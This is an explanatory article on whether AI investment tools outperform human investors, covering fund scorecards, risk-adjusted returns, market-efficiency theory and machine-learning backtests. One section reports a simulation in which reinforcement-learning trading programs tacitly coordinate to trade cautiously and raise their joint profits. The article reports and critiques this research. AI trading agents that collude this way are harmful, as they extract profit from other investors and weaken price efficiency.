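# Can AI investment tools outperform human investors? The evidence from financial markets

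## What is compared and how outperformance is measured

AI investment tools are computer systems that forecast the prices of shares and other securities, choose which to hold, or place the trades. Hedge funds and banks use them, private savers can now rent them, and some sellers promise better returns than a human investor would get. Checking these promises requires the same methods economists have long used to assess human investors. In 1933 Alfred Cowles, an American economist, statistically tested the best records of stock market forecasters and concluded that they were probably due to chance. *Measuring the Managers* (Ganti, 2026) begins a short history of such tests with Cowles and finds that little has changed, with most professional managers trailing the market most of the time.

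Given that finding, whether an AI tool earns more than human investors is a separate question from whether it earns more than an index fund. An index fund is a cheap fund that holds every share in a published list, such as the S&P 500 index of 500 large American companies. Most professionals earn less than an index fund, so a tool can earn more than they do and still earn less than the fund.

### The machines and the people

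"AI investing" covers at least five kinds of system, and evidence about one seldom applies to another. The oldest are fixed-rule algorithms, in which a person writes the rule and a computer carries it out. One such rule is to hold the fifty shares that rose most over the past year and update the list every month. A machine-learning program instead uses past data to estimate how company traits, such as size or recent share price movements, relate to later returns, and ranks today's shares accordingly. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research up to August 2026, describes machine-learning models that use hundreds of company characteristics at once.

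A language model is an AI system trained on text, such as GPT or Claude. An investor can give it news reports or company accounts and ask which shares to buy. It becomes a trading agent when it is connected to market data and a broker's order system and can trade without anyone approving each trade. Zhu and Cai use the word "autonomy" only for systems with documented authority to act, because a link to an order system shows only that orders can go through.

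Automated advice services, or robo-advisers, spread a saver's money over a mix of funds, usually index funds, based on the saver's answers about age, goals and tolerance for losses. They restore the mix when price changes shift it. Most do not try to pick winning shares, so a good year for a robo-adviser is not evidence that a machine can pick them.

Actual funds often combine several of these. A systematic (or quantitative) investor trades by rules or models run on a computer, with or without AI, while a discretionary investor decides each trade by judgement. A fund is AI-driven only if machine learning or a language model produces its forecasts or trades. A discretionary fund remains discretionary if its manager uses a chatbot only to summarise annual reports.

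The human investors are just as varied. Managers of mutual funds, which pool the public's savings, mostly buy and hold shares, and their returns are public. Hedge fund managers serve institutions and rich clients, may borrow money and bet on falling prices, and can choose whether to report their results to commercial databases. Analysts at banks and brokers publish earnings forecasts and buy or sell ratings but usually manage no money, so researchers who want to compare returns have to build hypothetical portfolios from the ratings. Households trade for themselves and, on average, hurt their returns by doing so, which makes beating them a much weaker result than beating hedge funds. Forecasting earnings better than analysts does not in itself show higher returns, because a forecast earns nothing until someone invests based on it. Zhu and Cai trace how value can be lost at each step from forecast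 to holdings to completed trades.

### Costs, risk and alpha

A benchmark is the index or group of rival funds that a return is compared with. The difference between a return and its benchmark is often small enough that investors state it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

Gross return is the return before costs and net return is the return after them, but authors differ over which costs they subtract. In the *SPIVA® Institutional Scorecard* from S&P Dow Jones Indices, Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty compute mutual funds' gross returns by adding the yearly fee back to the net return, so trading costs stay subtracted. In a simulated strategy, "gross" usually means before any costs at all. According to Zhu and Cai, a full account would subtract commissions and fees, the spread between buying and selling prices, the price movement caused by the order itself, losses from delay,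 the cost of borrowing money or shares, and charges specific to the trading venue. They also warn that a strategy described as net is net only of the costs its authors modeled, a caution that applies to most of the literature.

Trading costs depend on turnover, the share of the portfolio that the investor replaces in a given period. If each complete replacement costs 10 basis points, a strategy that replaces its portfolio ten times a year loses one percentage point of annual return. Costs also rise with order size, because large orders push prices against the investor. This limits a strategy's capacity, the amount of money it can manage before its own trades use up its gains.

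After costs comes risk. Take a fund that returned 12% in a year when the index returned 10% and cash in the bank 2%. The fund looks two points better. But suppose its shares swing more widely than the market, so that for every 1% the market gains over cash the fund tends to gain 1.25%, with losses magnified in the same way. Economists call this sensitivity the fund's beta. An investor with the same exposure to the market and no skill whatever would have expected

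2% + 1.25 × (10% − 2%) = 12%

which is exactly what the fund earned. Alpha is the part of a return left after subtracting what the risks taken would have earned, and here it is zero. A saver could have had the same result by borrowing 25 cents for every dollar of savings at the cash rate and putting the whole $1.25 into an index fund: a gain of 12.5% less half a point of interest. In a year when the index falls 10%, the same fund should lose 13%. And if the manager has yet to deduct a fee of 1%, alpha after fees is minus 1%.

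The correction can also make a fund look better. A hedge fund whose bets on rising and falling shares cancel out has a beta near zero. If it had earned 6% in that first year, it would have trailed the index by four percentage points but still had an alpha of 4%.

The sum above is the simplest factor model, a formula that estimates what a portfolio should earn from its exposures. Larger versions add known styles of investing, such as a preference for small companies, for cheap shares ("value") or for shares that have recently risen ("momentum"). The researcher fits the fund's past returns to the returns of these styles:

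return above cash = alpha + b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × value + b₄ × momentum + noise

The first half of 2026 illustrates why a measure of outperformance should account for company size. *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 rose 10% and the S&P SmallCap 600, an index of small American companies, rose 24%. A program that put 80% of its money into the first index and 20% into the second, without evaluating any company, would have made 12.8% and beaten the S&P 500 by 2.8 points. If the S&P 500 were the only benchmark, those 2.8 points could be mistaken for skill. A model with a size factor would attribute them to the small companies. Alpha therefore depends on the model used to calculate it, and readers can learn very little from an alpha if the author doesn't name the model.

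The Sharpe ratio needs no factor model. It is the average return above cash divided by the volatility, or standard deviation, of that return. If the index in the example has a volatility of 16%, its Sharpe ratio is 8 / 16 = 0.5. If the fund with a beta of 1.25 only magnifies the index, it has a volatility of 20% and a Sharpe ratio of 10 / 20 = 0.5, so this measure also shows no outperformance. Sharpe ratios from different papers are hard to compare. Zhu and Cai decline to pool them because researchers calculate them at different frequencies, with different amounts of borrowing and different assumptions about costs.

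### How long a record has to be

Even a correctly computed alpha is an estimate, and a year or two of returns gives a poor one. Suppose an investor's true alpha is 2% a year, and that the part of the return which the factor model leaves unexplained varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 4%. Dividing the first by the second gives the information ratio, here 0.5. Averaging over T years shrinks the error of the estimate to 4% divided by the square root of T. Hence

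t = alpha ÷ (volatility ÷ √T) = information ratio × √T

The t-statistic is the number of standard errors between the measured alpha and zero. Researchers usually require a value of about 2, because if the true alpha were zero, chance would produce a result at least that far from zero, in either direction, roughly one time in twenty. The t-statistic equals the annual information ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of years, so with an information ratio of 0.5 it takes sixteen years to reach 2.

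| Information ratio | Years until t = 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 |

Using daily or monthly returns does not shorten the time needed to detect alpha, because each observation contains less alpha relative to its noise, which cancels the benefit of having more observations.

A contest between a person and a machine is a weak test of skill, even over many years. An investor with a true information ratio of 0.5 has about a 60% chance of showing a positive alpha after three months and 69% after a year, compared with 50% for an investor with no skill. After sixteen years, the expected t-statistic for the skilled investor is 2, so about half of investors with that ratio would still fall below 2.

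The calculation also assumes a single record, chosen before anyone saw the results. Out of a hundred strategies with no real advantage, two or three will have a t-statistic above 2 by luck, and a firm that publishes only those will appear skilled. The threshold therefore has to rise with the number of attempts, so Zhu and Cai want to know how many models, prompts and periods a researcher tried before reporting one.

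Human investors with strong records deserve the same suspicion. If chance alone decided which funds ranked in the top half each year, one in sixteen of this year's top-half funds would stay there for each of the next four years. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* charts actual funds alongside the rate expected from chance, and describes success as fleeting, although it lasted more often than in previous years.

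### Tests on past data and tests recorded in advance

Because few people will wait sixteen years to judge a new model, researchers use backtests, which simulate how a strategy would have performed on past data. A backtest produces decades of simulated returns in an afternoon, but it is easy to get wrong.

Look-ahead bias occurs when the simulation uses information that was not available at the time, such as company accounts in their later, revised form. A language model can introduce this bias because its training data may include the results of the year being simulated. Survivorship bias occurs when the data cover only companies or funds that still exist. Leaving out the failures overstates the average return investors could have earned.

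In a prospective test, the researcher records the choices before anyone knows the outcome, which removes look-ahead. The test need not involve money. Zhu and Cai distinguish a paper portfolio fixed in advance from an audited record of live trading. The paper portfolio guards against hindsight but does not show the prices at which real orders would have been filled. A live record shows orders, prices and costs for the sum invested and the period covered, but it does not establish that the gains will last or that the strategy would work with more money. In both cases the t-statistic depends on the length of the record, and tests that began only after the latest models appeared are still short.

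### How human professionals have done

The best-known record of human managers' performance is SPIVA (S&P Indices Versus Active), a scorecard that S&P Dow Jones Indices has published since 2002. As Edwards explains in *SPIVA By the Numbers*, the company's analysts list every actively managed fund on sale at the start of a period and assign an index to each fund category. At the end of the period, they count the funds that survived and beat their index. They treat all other funds as underperformers, including those that closed or merged during the period, which avoids survivorship bias.

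The figures below show the share of American mutual funds that trailed, after fees, over periods ending in December 2025. The one-, five- and ten-year figures come from Edwards and from the institutional scorecard. For twenty years, *Most stock-picking pros underperformed in 2025's market rollercoaster* (Ro, 2026) reports S&P's figure for large-company funds, and *Active Management's Persistent Failure* (Swedroe) reports S&P's figure for all domestic stock funds. The S&P 1500 covers large, medium and small companies.

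| Period | Large-company funds behind the S&P 500 | All domestic stock funds behind the S&P 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 79% | 80% |
| 5 years | 89% | 91% |
| 10 years | 86% | 90% |
| 20 years | 93% | 95% |

Ganti and colleagues report that 67% of actively managed large-company funds trailed the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, even though strong returns from smaller companies gave stock pickers a chance to beat it. The scorecard's 25 years include only three in which a majority of these funds beat the index. Active investors trail as a group because together they hold roughly the market and pay more than index investors do to hold it.

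Most funds counted as underperforming over a single year are still running. Over twenty years, most of the funds counted this way have closed, at least among the large-company funds with no particular style that Ganti examined. Of all domestic stock funds, 47.3% lasted the full twenty years.

The standard counts compare raw returns. An older supplement, S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Risk-Adjusted SPIVA® Scorecard*, divides each fund's return by its volatility to address the objection that active managers might earn less because they take less risk. The twenty-year figures that Swedroe cites don't support this objection, since the adjustment raises the share of domestic funds that trailed from 95.0% to 97.7%.

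Fees explain part of the shortfall. Over ten years, 85.6% of mutual funds that invest in large companies trailed the S&P 500 after fees, compared with 77.9% before fees, though S&P had before-fee data for a smaller set of funds. The fair comparison for a simulated AI portfolio that pays no management fee is with human returns before fees. Comparing it with returns after fees gives it an advantage unrelated to choosing shares.

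Three finance professors, Martijn Cremers, Jon Fulkerson and Timothy Riley, argued in May 2026 that the SPIVA scorecard understates how well investors in active funds have done. The Investment Adviser Association's *Active Management Performs Much Better Than SPIVA U.S. Scorecard States* (2026), a press release from the trade body whose council of active managers supported the study, describes their three changes to the method. The professors compare active funds with real index funds instead of a costless index, weight each fund by the money in it, and count a closed fund's performance up to its closure. With these changes, 43% of the money in domestic stock funds outperformed over the five years to 2024, while SPIVA reported that 15% of funds did.

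Powell, who writes for an advisory firm that favours index funds, accepts the first change. He is wary of the second because large funds tend to charge less and often grew large after a good run, so weighting by assets partly reflects low fees and hindsight. He rejects the third because it leaves out how investors fare when a fund closes and they have to move their money elsewhere. Everyone in this dispute has a stake in it, including S&P, which earns licence fees from index funds. But even by the professors' own method, 55% of the money underperformed over twenty years, compared with 92% of funds by SPIVA's count. For a comparison with AI, SPIVA's count is the right one if the AI would replace a manager picked at random, and the asset-weighted figure is right if it would replace human management of the average dollar.

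Both sides accept changing the benchmark to real index funds, but most active managers still fall short of it. Morningstar, a fund research company, has made the comparison that way for years. Morningstar (2026) found that just over 40% of active American funds, including bond and property funds, survived and beat the average index fund in their category in the twelve months to June 2026. Over ten years, about 75% fell short, and just 5% of the funds that buy large, fast-growing companies succeeded, according to InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026* (2026). Among stock funds sold in Europe, 28.4% succeeded over one year and 11.9% over ten, according to Gorbatikov and Garcia-Zarate's *European Active/Passive Barometer* (2026).

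### Beating the manager and beating the market

An AI portfolio can beat the average professional and still trail the index. Institutional accounts are portfolios that professionals run for pension funds and other large clients. Ganti and colleagues found that those invested in large American companies earned an average of 13.46% a year before fees over the ten years to 2025, while the S&P 500 returned 14.82%. An AI portfolio of similar shares that made 14% a year could truthfully advertise that it beat the average professional by 0.54 percentage points a year, but it would have trailed the index by 0.82 points. Over the ten years, $10,000 would have grown to about $35,400 with the average manager, $37,100 with the AI and $39,800 in the index.

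Even a fund that ranks high among human managers can trail the S&P 500. About 86% of large-company mutual funds did worse than the index over the decade, so a fund could have beaten four in five of those on sale at the start and still trailed the index.

In other markets, the index can be the easier of the two standards to beat. The average institutional account invested in small American companies earned 10.82% a year before fees, about one percentage point more than the S&P SmallCap 600's 9.81%. SPIVA still counts 58% of these accounts as trailing the index, which is possible because it treats closed accounts, more than a third of the total, as having trailed. Institutional managers also report their own results voluntarily. A study comparing AI with human investors in small-company stocks therefore needs both standards, because an AI that beats the index may have done no better than the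 average professional did before fees.

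## Why a machine might win and why its lead might shrink

A program that beats human investors, or the index, has to do something its rivals can't, or can't do as cheaply. The case for AI rests on three such advantages, all of which can be tested: speed, the ability to take in more data, and consistency in following rules.

If a program profits from speed, its gains should come from trades placed just after news arrives, and they should disappear in a simulation that delays every order. But a program that reacts in one second gains little if its rivals react in half a second. If it profits from processing data, its forecasts should stay useful after a researcher subtracts what familiar styles such as value and momentum already predict. To test whether steadiness helps, a researcher could give the same rule to a program and to people who are free to override it, then compare the results. Steadiness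 can't make up for a bad rule, though, because the program will keep following the rule even as it loses money.

### Many small bets

The claim about data has a formula behind it, which quantitative investors call the fundamental law of active management:

information ratio = skill × √(number of independent bets per year)

Skill here means the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, where 0 is guesswork and 1 is perfect foresight. For simple up-or-down bets, a skill of 0.05 means being right 52.5% of the time, and a skill of 0.02 means being right 51% of the time.

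Suppose an analyst who knows 40 companies well has a skill of 0.05 and makes one bet a year on each. Her information ratio is 0.05 × √40, or 0.32. A program with a skill of only 0.02 that bets on 1,000 companies has a ratio of 0.02 × √1,000, or 0.63. The program would need 10 years to reach a t-statistic of 2, and the analyst would need 40.

Most of the difficulty lies in the word "independent". Twenty bets on banks may be little more than one bet on interest rates. If only 100 of the program's 1,000 bets are independent, its ratio drops to 0.20, well below the analyst's. Very little overlap is enough to do this. When N bets of equal size all have the same correlation r with one another, they are worth

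N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

independent bets. With N at 1,000, a correlation of just 0.009 brings the number down to 100. At that correlation even a million bets would be worth only about 111. A program can recover some of the loss by hedging whatever its bets have in common, but it first has to know what that is.

The law also leaves out trading costs, which add up over a thousand bets, although Zhu and Cai cite a study of institutional trades that found some investment styles cheaper to run than pessimists had assumed. The law shows how a machine with poor judgement could beat a good analyst, but whether it does depends on how much its bets overlap and how much they cost to trade.

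### Who pays for the winnings

When a machine buys a share for less than it is worth, someone else sells it for too little. William Sharpe, a Nobel laureate in economics, used this fact in 1991 as the basis for an argument about all active investors, meaning anyone whose portfolio departs from the proportions of the market. In *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, Pedersen quotes Sharpe's claim that the argument needs only "the laws of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division".

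Suppose the shares in a market are worth $100 billion and return 10%. Index investors own $40 billion of them and gain $4 billion. Active investors own the other $60 billion and gain $6 billion, so they also earn 10% on average. If index investors pay costs of 0.1% and active investors pay 1%, index investors keep 9.9% and active investors keep an average of 9%.

Replacing people with machines doesn't change the total return on active money. Say AI-driven funds run $10 billion of the $60 billion in active money and earn 12% before costs. The other $50 billion then earns 9.6%. If the AI funds grew to $30 billion and still earned 12%, the other $30 billion would earn 8%. If AI ran all $60 billion, it would earn 10% before costs and trail the index after costs.

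By this arithmetic, AI can beat human investors as long as enough money stays with people who lose to it. Professionals as a group can beat the index if amateurs lose enough. But AI's lead must shrink as machines manage more of the active money, because less of that money is left with investors who lose to them.

The sum is exact only if index investors buy before the period starts and don't trade until it ends. Real index funds have to trade when companies issue new shares or join the index, and active investors can profit from those trades. CFA Institute's *From Sharpe to Pedersen* (2025) concludes from Pedersen's work that active management isn't zero-sum. This weakens Sharpe's result, but evidently not by enough for most of the mutual funds in the SPIVA counts to beat their benchmarks.

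### The price of information

Sharpe's arithmetic doesn't determine how large the winnings can be. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz explained why the winnings can't fall to zero. If prices already reflected everything that research could uncover, investors who paid for research wouldn't earn the money back. They would stop doing research, and prices would no longer reflect what it could uncover.

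In their model, traders choose between a safe asset and a risky one. Anyone who pays a cost c learns part of the risky asset's return in advance, while the rest is unknowable. Traders who don't pay try to infer the information from the price, but random changes in the supply of the asset blur what they see. As more traders pay, the price gives away more of what they know, and each has fewer uninformed traders to profit from. Traders keep switching until paying and not paying are equally attractive. At that point

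share of the knowable part missing from the price = (e^(2ac) − 1) ÷ n

where a is the traders' aversion to risk and n is the variance of the knowable part of the return divided by the variance of the unknowable part. If a × c is 0.025 and n is 0.25, the price misses about 21% of what is knowable. Halve the cost of information and it misses about 10%.

If AI makes research cheaper for everyone, prices should reflect more information, leaving less to find. Informed traders still trade better than uninformed ones, but their advantage only covers what they spent on information. An AI fund in such a market would look superior before the costs of data, computing and staff are deducted, but ordinary afterwards. An influx of careless traders would not help for long. Their mistakes raise the reward for being informed, which draws in more informed traders, and in this model the two effects on the price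 cancel exactly. If information becomes cheap enough, everybody buys it and holds the same view, and trading stops.

Grossman and Stiglitz could prove all this only for a special case, with a single trading period, normally distributed returns and traders too small to move the price. Their model also assumes that everyone pays the same for the same information. A firm whose AI gathered information for less than its rivals paid would keep the difference, presumably until they caught up.

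### Money follows skill

Even an investor with a lasting advantage may not pass it on to clients. Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, assume that managers differ in skill, which everyone learns about from past returns; that skill earns less per dollar as a fund grows towards its capacity; and that clients move money freely to any fund they expect to beat the index.

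Take a manager whom clients expect to beat the index by 6.5 percentage points a year on the first dollar, before costs and fees. She charges 1.5%, and trading costs take one point of return for every $100 million in the fund. Clients keep adding money until nothing is left for them:

6.5 − 5 − 1.5 = 0

which happens at $500 million. After a good year they raise their estimate of her skill to 7.5 points. At the old size they could now expect to beat the index by one point, so money comes in until the fund reaches $600 million and the expected gain is zero again. Her fee income has gone from $7.5 million to $9 million a year. All of the reward for skill goes to the manager.

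The same arithmetic applies if a program replaces the human manager. A program that spreads its orders over a thousand stocks may be able to manage more money before its returns fall, but the fund's owner gets that benefit. The argument is weaker for a firm that trades its own capital or turns new clients away.

A fund with zero alpha after fees may therefore still have a skilled manager. Berk and Green chose the distribution of skill that made their model resemble American data on how long funds survive and how strongly investors respond to past returns. With that distribution, about 80% of managers could beat a 1.5% fee on the first dollar they managed. Berk and Green judged the fit by eye, and the 80% is inferred from the model rather than measured, so it depends on the model being right.

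Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that the model's mathematics mishandle cases where investment returns themselves push a fund away from its best size, and offers a different model of skill. The assumption that clients move their money freely is also too strong for bad funds. Berk and Tonks (2007), in *Return Persistence and Fund Flows in the Worst Performing Mutual Funds*, found that funds with two poor years in a row tend to keep doing poorly, because their remaining investors don't withdraw their money. A failing AI fund could therefore trail for years, even though a successful one would soon look average.

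### Patterns that fade after publication

Published research offers a good test of how quickly rivals use up an advantage, because the publication date shows when anyone could start copying it. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, took 97 variables that academic studies had found to predict share returns and built a portfolio on each. They compared each portfolio's returns during the years the original study covered, between the end of those years and publication, and after publication.

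Compared with the original study, returns were 26% lower between the end of the study's data and its publication, and 58% lower after publication. A pattern that earned 1% a month in the study would have earned 0.74% and then 0.42%. Few investors could have read the study before publication, so McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as the most that statistical bias (the luck that comes with testing many patterns) could explain. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the pattern and traded on it.

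Other details fit that reading. Returns fell furthest for the patterns that had originally earned the most, as they would if those patterns attracted the most money. Returns held up better in shares that are risky or expensive to trade. After publication, portfolios built on different published patterns also began to move more closely together. This matters for a machine that relies on many small bets, because those bets become less independent when the same investors make all of them.

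The split between luck and learning is rough. In McLean and Pontiff (2013), an earlier draft that covered 82 variables, the declines were about 10% and 35%, and the 10% decline was not statistically different from zero. Researchers also disagree about how many of these patterns were ever real, and if more of them were flukes, competition explains less of the fading. Zhu and Cai describe one team that found most of 452 patterns too weak to pass the usual statistical test, and another that reproduced nearly all of 319.

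Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, extend the idea to AI. They measure a signal by its half-life, the time it takes to lose half its value:

half-life = 0.693 ÷ (natural decay rate + extra decay from AI)

Meng and Chen take a natural decay rate of 0.012 a month from McLean and Pontiff's work, which gives a signal a half-life of 58 months without AI. If 70% of institutions use AI and their signals have a correlation of 0.6, the half-life in the model falls to 18 months. A signal worth 4% a year would then be worth 1% after three years, compared with 2.6% without AI. The mechanism is plausible, since programs trained on the same data will often pick the same shares. But the 18 months is an output of the model, and what Meng and Chen call empirical validation consists of simulations calibrated to real data. Actual returns are better evidence, and Zhu and Cai mention research in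 which the early lead of AI hedge funds faded as the technology spread.

### Trading programs that hold back

These arguments for a shrinking lead depend on rivals competing the gains away. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which this doesn't happen. Two trading programs know what an asset is worth and trade it against investors who don't, through a market maker who sets the price. A new asset replaces the old one every period. The programs learn by trial and error, using a method called reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table of how profitable every order size has been in every situation. It starts by trying orders at random and increasingly repeats the most profitable ones. The programs cannot communicate, and nobody has programmed them to cooperate.

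When two competing traders know an asset is cheap, both buy heavily, which raises the price each pays. By the model's formulas, two traders acting as a cartel would each place orders a quarter smaller and earn roughly an eighth more. In a market with little random trading, the programs got about three quarters of the way from competition to cartel, with profits about 10% above the competitive level.

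The two programs earned their extra profit by reacting to prices. If the last price had moved only moderately, both placed small orders. After a large move, such as one caused by a single trader's oversized order, both placed large orders for about two periods, which cut profits for both. A program that placed an oversized order therefore gained once and then earned less in the periods that followed. When Dou and colleagues removed the last price from the programs' inputs, the extra profit disappeared.

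With a lot of random trading, prices are too noisy for this to work, yet profits stayed above the competitive level because of what the researchers call "artificial stupidity". When a large order loses heavily through bad luck, the program gives it a low score and rarely tries it again. When a large order does well through good luck, its score is too high, but the program keeps using it and so corrects the score. Over time both programs come to trade too cautiously, which raises profits for both.

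In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and the researchers' own abstract rules out any agreement. His objection to the word is fair, but it doesn't change the profits.

The simulation's assumptions are a more serious limit. Both programs know the asset's value perfectly, so the result doesn't show whether AI forecasts better than people do. The extra profit is measured against competing traders with the same knowledge. No new traders can enter, although profits like these would attract some. In the low-noise market, the programs' ability to hold back together weakened once there were four or more of them. Learning took between 20 million and 50 billion trading periods in a market whose rules never changed. Hedge funds do train trading programs in simulated markets, as Dou and colleagues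 note, but real markets don't stay the same for that long. The result is most relevant to markets where a few similar programs do most of the informed trading.

### What the data should show

If a fund's clients earn zero alpha, several of these arguments could explain it, but the machine may also have no skill. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher needs the fund's returns before and after fees, its size over time, and the date from which rivals could have copied its method.

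| Argument | What the data should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Many small bets | A slight edge on each share, spread over many unrelated holdings | Profits that come from a few large positions or one common theme |
| Sharpe's arithmetic | AI and human active money together trail the index after costs, and AI's lead narrows as its share of active money grows | An average active dollar that beats the index after costs, beyond what index funds lose on their own trades |
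| Costly information | AI investors are ahead before paying for data and computing, and about level afterwards | A lasting lead after all research costs, using tools anyone can buy |
| Money follows skill | Successful AI funds grow, and their clients' later alpha is close to zero | Large funds open to new money whose clients go on earning alpha |
| Copying | Returns fall once a method is public, and fall least in shares that are hard to trade | Returns that hold up for years after publication |
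| Programs that hold back | Profits stay high where a few similar programs dominate, and prices there reflect less information | Profits that drop to the competitive level with only two or three programs |

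## Forecasting models tested on past prices

If a machine's advantage comes from making many small bets, it should appear in programs that use company data to forecast the returns of thousands of shares. In some backtests, such programs earn more than 2% a month. The amount an investor could have kept depends on the data available to the program at the time and what its trades would have cost.

### From company data to a portfolio

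The researcher starts with a table that has one row for each share in each month. Most columns hold characteristics of the company, such as its size, the value of its assets relative to its share price, and its return over the past year. The last column holds the share's return over the following month, which the program has to predict. Companies publish their accounts late, so the researcher delays each figure. *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2018), the study that later work most often copies, delayed quarterly figures by at least four months and annual figures by at least six. A mistake at this step can create false profits, and Zhu and Cai report that this happened in one well-known result.

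A tree model sorts the rows with yes-or-no questions. It might first separate shares that rose over the past year from those that fell, then divide the ones that rose by company size. Its forecast for each group is the average return of the group's past members. To choose a question, the program tries the available characteristics and cut-off points and keeps the pair that most reduces the squared forecasting error. Because one tree is crude, a boosted model adds up many small ones, each fitted to the errors left by the trees before it. A neural network passes the characteristics through layers of weighted sums and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error.

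Both methods can find interactions, in which one characteristic matters only in combination with another. For example, a recent price rise might predict further gains for small companies but not for large ones. A linear formula gives each characteristic a fixed weight, so it misses interactions unless the researcher adds them.

Flexible programs also fit noise, so researchers divide the past into three periods. Gu and colleagues trained their models on data from 1957 to 1974, used 1975 to 1986 to choose settings, such as how many trees to add or when to stop adjusting a network's weights, and tested the models on data from 1987 onward. After each test year, they moved the periods forward by a year and refitted the models.

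At the end of each month in the test period, the program forecasts each share's return for the next month. The researcher ranks the shares by forecast, buys the top tenth and sells the bottom tenth short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. The two sides are equal in value, so much of the market's movement cancels out, and the return mostly reflects how well the forecasts ranked the shares.

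### The founding result

Gu and colleagues applied this procedure to nearly 30,000 American shares. They combined each of 94 characteristics with eight measures of market and economic conditions, then added the original characteristics and industry labels, for a total of 920 inputs. They compared thirteen models, from ordinary linear regression to neural networks with up to five layers.

They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in returns that a model explains, here compared with a forecast of zero return for every share. Regression on all 920 inputs scored −3.46%, which is worse than the zero forecast. Regression on only size, value and momentum scored 0.16%, tree models about 0.33%, and the best neural network 0.40%. An R² of 0.40% corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.06 between forecasts and outcomes. That is about as accurate as the analyst in the earlier example,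 who followed 40 companies, but the network's forecasts covered more than 6,000 shares a month.

These slight improvements in forecasting produced large simulated returns. With holdings weighted by company size, a portfolio based on a four-layer network's forecasts earned 2.26% a month with a Sharpe ratio of 1.35, compared with 0.94% and 0.61 for one based on a regression on three characteristics. After adjustment for the market and five investing styles, the network's alpha was 1.76% a month, with a t-statistic of 6. The network's portfolio lost 33% in its worst month, and none of these figures includes trading costs.

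The network's Sharpe ratio rose to 2.45 when the researchers invested the same amount in each company, regardless of its size. It fell to 1.69 when they left out the smallest companies.

Gu and colleagues also compared the network with an investor who simply held the S&P 500. They combined the network's forecasts for individual companies into a forecast for the index, then raised or lowered the holding in the index each month. This strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.77, compared with 0.51 for the index investor, again before costs.

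### Predictors known only in hindsight

Later studies reported Sharpe ratios as high as 2.75, but most share a weakness with the founding study in how they chose the characteristics used to predict returns. Academics published many of these predictors only in the 1990s and 2000s, after searching past returns for patterns that had worked. A program that begins trading in 1987 with the full list therefore benefits from later research, even if every number it uses was available at the time. Sterling Yan, a finance professor who has studied the problem, says in Croft's *Are Machine Learning Investment Returns Overstated?* that investors in the 1960s could not have known what academics would publish decades later.

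In *Machine learning from a "Universe" of signals*, Li, Rossi, Yan and colleagues (2025) tried to give a program only the information an investor could have had at the time. They put 240 items from company accounts through 76 mechanical transformations, such as changes and ratios, and kept all 18,113 usable signals without screening them for predictive value. They then used boosted trees to forecast returns a year ahead and updated the portfolio once a year from 1987 to 2019.

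The portfolio earned 0.95% a month before costs when it held an equal sum in each share. Li and colleagues gave the same kind of model two lists of published predictors to check that their programming hadn't caused the weaker result.

| Inputs to the boosted trees | Sharpe ratio, equal sums in each share |
|---|---|
| 18,113 accounting signals | 1.02 |
| 94 published characteristics | 2.35 |
| 207 published predictors from another collection | 3.64 |

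Weighted by company size, the portfolio built on accounting signals earned 0.40% a month and had a Sharpe ratio of only 0.30.

Hindsight probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The published lists include recent price movements, which Gu and colleagues found to be the most informative inputs, while the accounting signals change once a year. When Li and colleagues gave the trees only each share's last 120 monthly returns, the Sharpe ratio with equal sums invested in each share was 1.77, which is closer to the results with published predictors but still below them.

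A simpler method of using the 18,113 signals performed better than the trees. Li and colleagues built a portfolio on each signal and ranked the portfolios every year by the t-statistic of their alpha to date. They then bought the top tenth and sold short the bottom tenth. The Sharpe ratio was 1.60 with holdings weighted equally and 1.17 with holdings weighted by company size. An investor could therefore have learned a good deal from public accounts, but not by giving all the signals to a standard machine-learning program. The ranking method also benefits from some hindsight, because two of the authors had already published a similar one in 2017 and a referee suggested adding it.

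In a draft titled *Real-time Machine Learning in the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) attributed the stronger results of earlier studies largely to look-ahead bias. In the published version, they put more weight on the human work of choosing and shaping the inputs. The two explanations are hard to separate because the people who chose the published predictors had usually seen the returns.

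### Small and hard-to-trade shares

Part of the founding result already came from the smallest companies. In *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions*, Avramov, Cheng and Metzker (2023) examined how much of the profit depends on shares that are hard to trade. They ran several machine-learning methods on all shares, then again excluding very small companies, companies without a credit rating, or companies in financial distress. Profits fell considerably without the smallest or the distressed companies, and also fell without periods of high market volatility. Pricing mistakes in hard-to-trade shares can last a long time because acting on them is expensive and risky.

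The restrictions hurt the more flexible methods most. Seminar slides on the study from Seoul National University, *Machine Learning vs Economic Restrictions* (2024), describe a linear method that did worse than the others on all shares but whose performance fell less under the restrictions. Swedroe describes another study with a similar result. In the usual academic setting, nonlinear models and a larger set of inputs each added about 1% a month. Once the researchers removed both the smallest companies and the predictors not yet public, most of the gain from nonlinear models disappeared.

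Gu and colleagues had offered evidence against this criticism. Their best network's R² was 0.70% for the 1,000 largest companies and 0.45% for the 1,000 smallest. But they measured R² against a forecast of zero, so it also rises when a model predicts the market as a whole, which adds little to the returns of a portfolio that buys and shorts equal amounts. Li and colleagues tested the portfolios directly in their 2023 draft and found weak returns among large companies, in some cases not statistically different from zero.

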